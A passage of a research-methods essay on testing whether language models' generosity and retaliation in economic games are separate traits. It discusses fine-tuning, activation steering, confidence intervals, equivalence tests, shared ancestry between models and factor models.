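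A similar method could produce copies at five levels of generosity instead of two. If retaliation changed steadily from one level to the next, that would be much more convincing evidence of a link between the two traits than a single difference between trained and untrained copies.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used games closer to those in the battery. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and another to balance self-interest with a moral rule that judges an action by what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The fine-tuned versions followed their assigned preferences more consistently than the original GPT-4o in a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game.

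These versions cannot show whether changing generosity also changes retaliation, because their assigned preferences determine both. The selfish player accepts any ultimatum offer that leaves it better off than rejecting. The moral player, as modeled here, accepts any offer, so neither should retaliate in the ultimatum game, however differently they behave elsewhere.

The study's description of preferences is still useful for designing training data. It has separate weights for disliking having less than the other player (α) and disliking having more (β). In the dictator game, each point given leaves the giver with 1 point less and narrows the gap by 2, so a β above 0.5 is enough to produce an equal split. A responder who accepts 20 points out of 100 ends up 60 points behind the proposer. If we ignore the moral rule, accepting is worth 20 − 60α, so the responder rejects only if α is above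 1/3.

GPT-4o's estimated β was 0.61 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.24 for people. That fits the nearly equal splits it made in Li and Shirado's dictator game. Its α was only 0.04, compared with 0.16 for people. But these are averages over many decisions. When an offer left GPT-4o with 15 points and the proposer with 85, it rejected 46% of the time, while people rejected 19% of the time. (Rejecting cost only 5 points, because both players still received 10.)

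A dictator who gives away half or less never ends up with less than the recipient, so those choices provide no information about α. A researcher could therefore train a model on such choices and see whether it also starts to reject low offers. If it does, the model has linked two preferences even though the training data involved only one of them.

### Steering as a cheaper intervention

Activation steering can change a model's behaviour without training. The researcher finds a direction for generosity, as Geng and colleagues did for character traits, by comparing the model's activations when it acts generously with those when it acts selfishly. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activations as the model answers a new prompt pushes it towards generosity, and subtracting it pushes the other way. To try another strength, the researcher only needs to rerun the prompts.

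*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* provides the most direct evidence so far that changing a model's generosity also changes its retaliation. The study derived a steering direction from Llama-3.1-8B's generous and selfish choices in the dictator game, then applied it to other games. In the trust game, steering towards generosity raised the average amount sent from 16.4% of the model's money to 43.2%, while reversing the direction lowered it to 2.8%. Steering towards generosity also raised the minimum offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. This fits a single norm-following or payoff-maximising factor better than a general niceness factor, which predicts a lower minimum.

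A less interesting explanation is that steering might move almost any numerical answer towards the middle of the range, since some components of the direction promote words such as "split", "equal" and "50", and others promote "zero" and "minimal". Steering caused no such shift on three arithmetic puzzles, but those have correct answers, which may be harder to change than an arbitrary choice. A better check would present one offer at a time and ask the model to accept or reject it, using neutral letters for the two options.

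Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered accept-or-reject decisions in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They trained a simple classifier to predict from Llama 3.3 70B's activations whether the model would accept an ultimatum offer, then used the classifier's weights as the steering direction. They targeted acceptance thresholds between 30 and 60 tokens out of 100. The threshold moved as intended, although the effect levelled off at the strongest settings. A responder with a threshold of 60 rejects even an equal split, so anyone using this method to study retaliation would need the control for fair offers.

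Fan and colleagues call this direction "altruism" because they labelled every accepted offer as high in altruism and every rejected one as low. Those labels assume that rejecting an offer reflects low altruism, but a test of separate traits is supposed to find out whether the two are related. Their study had no giving game, so the direction may have nothing to do with generosity. Applying it to the dictator game would be a simple test.

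Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built separate directions for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B. The altruism direction raised average giving in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. The forgiveness direction made Qwen's answers score as more forgiving when another model rated them, but it made Qwen's choices in a costly punishment game less forgiving.

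Steering with each direction in both kinds of game would also produce a two-by-two table. It would be less trustworthy than the fine-tuning table, because a steering failure can be mistaken for a real effect. For example, steering Qwen strongly away from altruism increased the amount it gave. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that steering's effects vary widely between behaviours and are often unreliable or counterproductive.

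Hahm and colleagues' results suggest that measuring the angle between the generosity and retaliation directions can't replace the games, because two behaviours can remain linked even when their directions are at right angles. Steering towards one of a character's habits also brought out the other, at peak rates of 60% to 90% of responses, depending on the character. When they removed the part of the first direction that overlapped with the second, the peak rates were still 60% to 80%.

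Those percentages are the highest from many combinations of layer and strength. Choosing the combination with the largest effect on punishment would exaggerate the link between generosity and retaliation. The researcher should choose the layer and strength using the giving games alone, before running the punishment games.

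## Sample size, shared ancestry and the choice between one factor and two

A researcher can fine-tune as many copies of a model as the budget allows, but can compare only a limited number of finished models, many of them closely related. Both facts restrict what researchers can conclude from a correlation across models.

### How precise a correlation is

The table gives the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of zero.

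| Independent units | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | ±0.70 |
| 25 | ±0.40 |
| 100 | ±0.20 |
| 212 | ±0.13 |
| 576 | ±0.08 |

These figures come from Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the correlation scale so that the uncertainty is about the same at every correlation. A correlation r becomes z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], with a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3), where N is the number of independent units. With 25 models, the standard error is 1/√22, or 0.21. The interval is therefore ±0.42 on the z scale, which converts back to a correlation of ±0.40.

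Playing more games with each model leaves N unchanged, so Affonso's thousands of trials still count as only 25 units.

With so few units, a non-significant correlation is weak evidence that generosity and retaliation are separate traits. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of 25 independent models would have only a 31% chance of finding a significant result. An observed correlation of 0.30 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.62, which includes both no relationship and a strong one.

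Psychologists often treat non-significant results as evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

### Testing for a correlation near zero

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the correlation is large enough to matter, rather than that it is zero. The researcher first chooses a margin, say ±0.20, and then runs two tests at the 5% level. The null hypothesis is a true correlation of +0.20 or more in one test and −0.20 or less in the other. If both are rejected, the true correlation is probably inside the margin. Checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin gives the same result.

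We can work out how many models this takes:

1. On the z scale, a correlation of 0.20 is 0.2027.
2. Both tests succeed if the observed z is closer to zero than 0.2027 − 1.645/√(N − 3).
3. If the true correlation is zero, the observed z has an 80% chance of being within 1.282/√(N − 3) of zero.
4. For an 80% chance of success, 0.2027 must therefore equal (1.645 + 1.282)/√(N − 3), so N is about 212.

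The same calculation gives 93 units for a margin of ±0.30 and 854 for ±0.10. Shieh (2021) calculated the same sample sizes in *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients*.

Even if the observed correlation is exactly zero, the two tests cannot both succeed with fewer than 69 units for a margin of ±0.20, or fewer than 32 for ±0.30. Shieh proposes an improved test that can succeed in smaller samples, but it doesn't help much. With 25 units, a margin of ±0.20 and a true correlation of zero, it succeeded in only 7.8% of simulations, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the true correlation were 0.20.

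These figures also assume that the true correlation is zero. If it is 0.10, the required sample rises from 212 to 593 for a margin of ±0.20, and from 93 to 145 for ±0.30.

The margin should depend on how the result will be used. For the company that tests only its negotiating agent's giving, a correlation of 0.30 would mean that giving accounts for 9% of the variance in retaliation. That is too little for one test to replace the other, so ±0.30 is a reasonable margin. *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, a study of people, used a stricter preregistered margin of ±0.15. Matching that margin would take about 378 units.

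### Why models are not independent

All these calculations assume that the units are unrelated, but language models can be related. Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, and fine-tuned models share most of their weights with the base model they came from. Developers also train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. For example, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill model in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, so it belongs to two families.

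*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting.

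But models with shared ancestry agree more often. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

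Models with different names can therefore be related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a way to detect this from their weights, and confirms that Mistral AI's Miqu-70B is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B.

Large public collections have the same problem. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They warn that many are fine-tunes, merged models or compressed copies of a few base models. Counting each one separately makes the estimates look more precise than they are and lets the largest model families dominate the results.

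### How many independent models 25 models are worth

The standard correction uses the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how similar members of the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than members of different groups and 1 if they are identical. When a researcher estimates an average from groups of m members, the effective sample size is the actual sample size divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

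Even weak similarity within groups can greatly reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgments, has 8,387 observations of 63 items, or about 133 per item. The intraclass correlation is only 0.066, but the effective sample size is about 870. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, has 8,830 responses to 350 repeated prompts. These are equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses, so the published confidence intervals should be about 2.3 times as wide.

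For a correlation, the loss depends on how strongly both scores run in families. If giving runs in families but punishment does not, relatives add no extra uncertainty, because the families with high giving scores have no shared tendency to punish more or less. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* gives formulas based on this principle for measurements repeated over time. Adapted to families of models, the formula is

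effective N = N / (1 + k × C<sub>g</sub> × C<sub>p</sub>)

where k is the average number of relatives that a model has in the sample, and C<sub>g</sub> and C<sub>p</sub> are the intraclass correlations for giving and punishment.

Of Affonso's 25 models, eight are from OpenAI, six each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek, and one each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. On average, a model shares its developer with (8×7 + 6×5 + 6×5 + 2×1) / 25, or 4.72, of the other models.

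| Intraclass correlation of both scores | Effective number of models | 95% interval around zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | ±0.40 |
| 0.23 | 20 | ±0.44 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | ±0.59 |
| 0.8 | 6.2 | ±0.80 |

The second row uses the value for the models' cooperation rates, about 0.23. This estimate is very uncertain because there are only seven developers, and the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 0.7. Models from the same developer may also resemble each other more or less in retaliation than they do in cooperation. The calculation treats the seven developers as unrelated, so it may overstate the effective sample size.

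Adding fine-tuned models from public collections would not solve the problem. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 fine-tunes, 50 from each of 20 base models, and both intraclass correlations are 0.8. The effective sample is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.64), or about 31. More fine-tunes of the same 20 models would barely increase it. Reaching an effective sample of 212 would take at least 136 unrelated base models.

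### Analysing related models

The simplest way to correct for shared ancestry is to subtract each developer's average from its models' scores, so that models are compared only with others from the same developer. In Affonso's sample, the models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba then add no information, because each is the only one from its developer, and the interval around a correlation of zero widens to about ±0.45. This analysis is also narrower, since it tests only whether a developer's more generous models retaliate more or less than its other models.

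A second remedy keeps the differences between developers but resamples each developer's models as a group. The researcher draws seven developers at random, allowing repeats, includes all the models from each, and computes the correlation. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the correlations form the confidence interval.

With only seven developers, this interval is crude. About a third of the draws would leave out OpenAI, which supplies eight of the 25 models. The correlation is also worth reporting with each developer removed in turn, since a single unusual developer, like Meta in Affonso's data, can hide a strong relationship.

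The most flexible remedy is a similarity matrix, which records how similar each pair of models is. It can show that two models from different companies are related, or that two from the same company have little in common. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes how to build one for open-weight models by comparing patterns in their weight matrices. The method distinguishes models with independent origins, models of different sizes from the same series, and models trained from a shared base.

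For closed models, researchers have to rely on outputs. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) used the similarity of models' outputs to build family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models, and the trees matched known relationships well. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that this method cannot determine which model came from which, but the calculation here needs only the degree of similarity.

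But models that write alike may still differ in how they give or punish. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested how far similarity on one task carries over to another. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much better two models' answers compressed together than apart, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs that were less similar by this measure shared fewer wrong answers in all ten benchmark families, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning.

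Similarity in writing therefore carries over only modestly to other tasks. A researcher should use the matrix to identify models that are probably related, then use the game scores to estimate how similar those models are. If the matrix came from answers to the games, the analysis would be circular.

Tieman and Markou also use the Vendi score, which turns a similarity matrix into an effective number of distinct models. Five identical models score 1 and five completely different ones score 5. A researcher could calculate this score before running any games to see whether another model adds much to the sample.

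### Differences between models and within them

If each model plays several personas, the data contain two relationships between giving and punishment. One is between the models' averages, and the other is between personas within the same model. Their covariances add up:

total covariance = covariance between models + average covariance within models

The smallest example has two models with two personas each.

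| Model | Persona | Giving | Punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Generous | 40 | 20 |
| A | Selfish | 20 | 40 |
| B | Generous | 60 | 40 |
| B | Selfish | 40 | 60 |

Model A averages 30 on both scores and model B averages 50 on both, so the model that gives more also punishes more, and the covariance between models is +100. Within each model, the generous persona gives more and punishes less, and the covariance is −100. The two cancel, so the total covariance is zero. A researcher who pooled all four rows would see no relationship and might report a dissociation, although giving and punishing are strongly related both between models and within them.

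In people, the relationship between giving and punishment also differs between societies and individuals. Experiments in 15 societies found more costly punishment in the more altruistic ones, even though giving and punishment are usually almost uncorrelated among individuals. The relationship among individuals can also vary from group to group. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* found that people who gave more also paid more to punish in one lowland community, but not in the others.

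Languages inherit features from their families, much as language models do, so linguists have a good method for separating correlations between families from correlations within them. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical statistical model that estimates both. In a test of generosity and retaliation, language models would replace the families and personas would replace the languages. A third level could represent developers.

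Estimating the within-model and between-model correlations together also keeps the first from biasing the second. If each model played five randomly chosen personas, the covariance between the models' averages would include a fifth of the within-model covariance. In the example above, that would add −20.

The average within-model relationship can still be misleading if models differ. Han and colleagues told models that they were either cooperative or selfish before a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When none of the penalties exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, the pattern reversed for Claude and Gemini. Researchers should therefore report the within-model correlation for each model as well as the average.

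### Comparing one factor with two

Once the level is clear, the researcher can ask how many factors explain the scores there. Besides one-factor and two-factor models, the researcher can also consider a general-plus-specific model, which has one factor that affects every score, one that affects only giving, and one that affects only punishment. The table shows the correlations each model predicts.

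| Model | Loadings | Giving with giving | Punishment with punishment | Giving with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Two uncorrelated factors | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Two factors that correlate at 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| General plus specific | 0.57 on the general factor and 0.57 on one specific factor | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The models in the last two rows make the same predictions, so no amount of data could distinguish them. They would differ only if some scores loaded more heavily than others on the general factor. Even then, six scores (three for giving and three for punishment) would be too few to give the general-plus-specific model a unique solution. Strengthening the general factor's effect on giving and weakening its effect on punishment can leave the correlations between the two groups unchanged, and the specific factors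 can offset the changes within each group.

Researchers learn more by fitting a model with two correlated factors and reporting the correlation between them, with its confidence interval, than by choosing between one factor and two. The two-factor model becomes a one-factor model when the correlation is 1, so researchers can use the estimate to judge how separate the traits are.

Software fits each factor model by choosing the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. A more flexible model nearly always fits better, even if it is only fitting noise. Hardy and colleagues illustrate this by comparing structures for six benchmarks. The table shows each structure's misfit on a standard index (lower is better) and how well it distinguished right from wrong answers in data held back from the analysis (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

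| Structure | Misfit | Prediction of new data |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General plus specific | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General plus correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last structure fits best, but three of the others predict new data better. Independent factors fit worst, although no other structure predicts new data better. A researcher who used only one column could easily choose the wrong structure.

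Hardy and colleagues also reassigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted each structure, to see how much of its advantage came from flexibility alone. The same check works for the battery, whose seven scores can be divided into groups of three and four in 35 ways. If the labels were arbitrary, the division into giving and punishment would have a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3%, of fitting better than all the others. Six scores can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the chance could not fall below 10%.

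### Why 25 models are too few for six scores

Six scores give 15 correlations, and with 25 independent models each correlation has a margin of error of up to about 0.40. Averaging the scores within each group helps, but not enough to choose between one factor and two. Suppose scores in the same group correlate at 0.40, about the average for giving decisions in the original human study, and the two factors correlate at 0.50.

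An average of three such scores has a reliability of (3 × 0.40) / (1 + 2 × 0.40), or 0.67, as a measure of its factor. The giving and punishment averages should therefore correlate at 0.50 × 0.67, or 0.33. With 25 models, the 95% interval around 0.33 runs from −0.07 to 0.64. Dividing by 0.67 gives an interval of −0.11 to 0.97 for the correlation between the factors, so the data would fit either two unrelated traits or almost a single one.

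With 100 independent models, the interval would run from 0.22 to 0.75 and exclude both extremes. Showing that the factors are nearly unrelated would take about 212 independent models rather than 93, because a margin of ±0.30 for the correlation between the factors shrinks to ±0.20 for the correlation between the averages. These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the reliability of 0.67 were known exactly.

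Published factor analyses of models' abilities often use more units. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) cites a minimum sample size of more than 100 and analyses 156 models. A single factor explains 75% of the variance in their scores on ten benchmarks. But many of these models are related, so the effective sample size may be below the minimum.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one component explains 90% of the variance in five benchmarks among just 19 models. An earlier analysis of 591 models found 66%. A small sample can reveal a factor that strong because every benchmark correlates highly with the others, but it would be much less useful for showing that two sets of scores are nearly unrelated.

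### Adjusting for reasoning and payoff-maximising

Reasoning effort and a tendency to maximise payoffs could each affect both giving and punishment, so a researcher should measure them. The researcher should record the reasoning effort setting and how much the model writes before it answers. To measure payoff-maximising, the researcher could use the version of the bucket task in which the model loses points by following the rule, since nobody else gains or loses. The researcher cannot separate payoff-maximising from norm-following with this score, but can still use it to adjust for both.

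The adjusted correlation is

(r<sub>gp</sub> − r<sub>gm</sub> × r<sub>pm</sub>) / √[(1 − r<sub>gm</sub>²)(1 − r<sub>pm</sub>²)]

where g is giving, p is punishment and m is payoff-maximising. Suppose giving and punishment each correlate at −0.6 with payoff-maximising, and at +0.36 with each other. The adjusted correlation is zero, so payoff-maximising fully accounts for the link between them. If giving and punishment had instead been uncorrelated, the adjusted correlation would be −0.36 / 0.64, or −0.56. Adjustment can therefore expose niceness that payoff-maximising had hidden.

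Adjusting for a noisy measure corrects too little. If the bucket score had a reliability of 0.5, adjustment would lower the correlation of 0.36 only to 0.22. Adjustment can also correct too much, because giving up points for someone else's benefit is part of generosity. The researcher should report the correlation both with and without adjustment. Each extra covariate reduces the effective sample by about one model, which matters when there are only 25.

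The effect of reasoning on cooperation varies between models. Several reasoning models that Li and Shirado tested cooperated far less than their non-reasoning counterparts, but Affonso's repeated games show much smaller changes. Cooperation fell from 39.8% to 39.3% when Claude Haiku 4.5 used extended thinking, and from 28.5% to 26.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model cooperated more than its non-reasoning one (36.6% against 31.0%). A single adjustment for all reasoning models would be wrong for some, so the analysis should let the effect differ between developers. Testing each model with and without reasoning, where it has both settings, would be better still.

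### A decision table

The table lists what a researcher could conclude from each result. For models and personas, "correlation" means the correlation between the giving and punishment factors. The margin of ±0.30 and the other cut-offs are judgement calls.

| Level | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Any | The giving scores do not correlate with one another, or the punishment scores do not | No conclusion about separate traits at this level |
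| Between models | The 90% interval is entirely within ±0.30 | The traits are separate across models, even if the correlation is not exactly zero |
| Between models | The 95% interval excludes zero, and the 90% interval extends beyond ±0.30 | The traits are related across models, but the cause is unknown |
| Between models | The 90% interval is entirely above 0.80 | One factor is an adequate description, though it could be norm-following or payoff-maximising |
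| Between models | The 95% interval includes zero, and the 90% interval extends beyond ±0.30 | Undetermined |
| Personas within a model | Any of the four results above | The same conclusion, but only about the characters this model plays |
| Fine-tuned copies | Training each trait changes the other by less than 30% as much, with the 90% intervals inside that limit | Each trait can change without the other in this starting model |
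| Fine-tuned copies | Training one trait clearly changes the other by more than 30% as much | Training that trait affects the other in this starting model, possibly in one direction only |
| Two levels | The correlations have opposite signs | Report both, and do not pool the data |

The researcher should finalize this table, the list of models, the family groupings and the covariates before collecting any data. Otherwise the researcher could easily widen the margin until a correlation fell inside it, or merge two families because the result looked cleaner.

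Fixing the table early also shows which conclusions a study can reach. With 25 models, the 90% interval is too wide to fit within ±0.30, so the study cannot show that the traits are separate. It could still detect a strong relationship, since an observed correlation between the two averages would be significant above about 0.40, or above about 0.59 if the effective sample were only 11.5.
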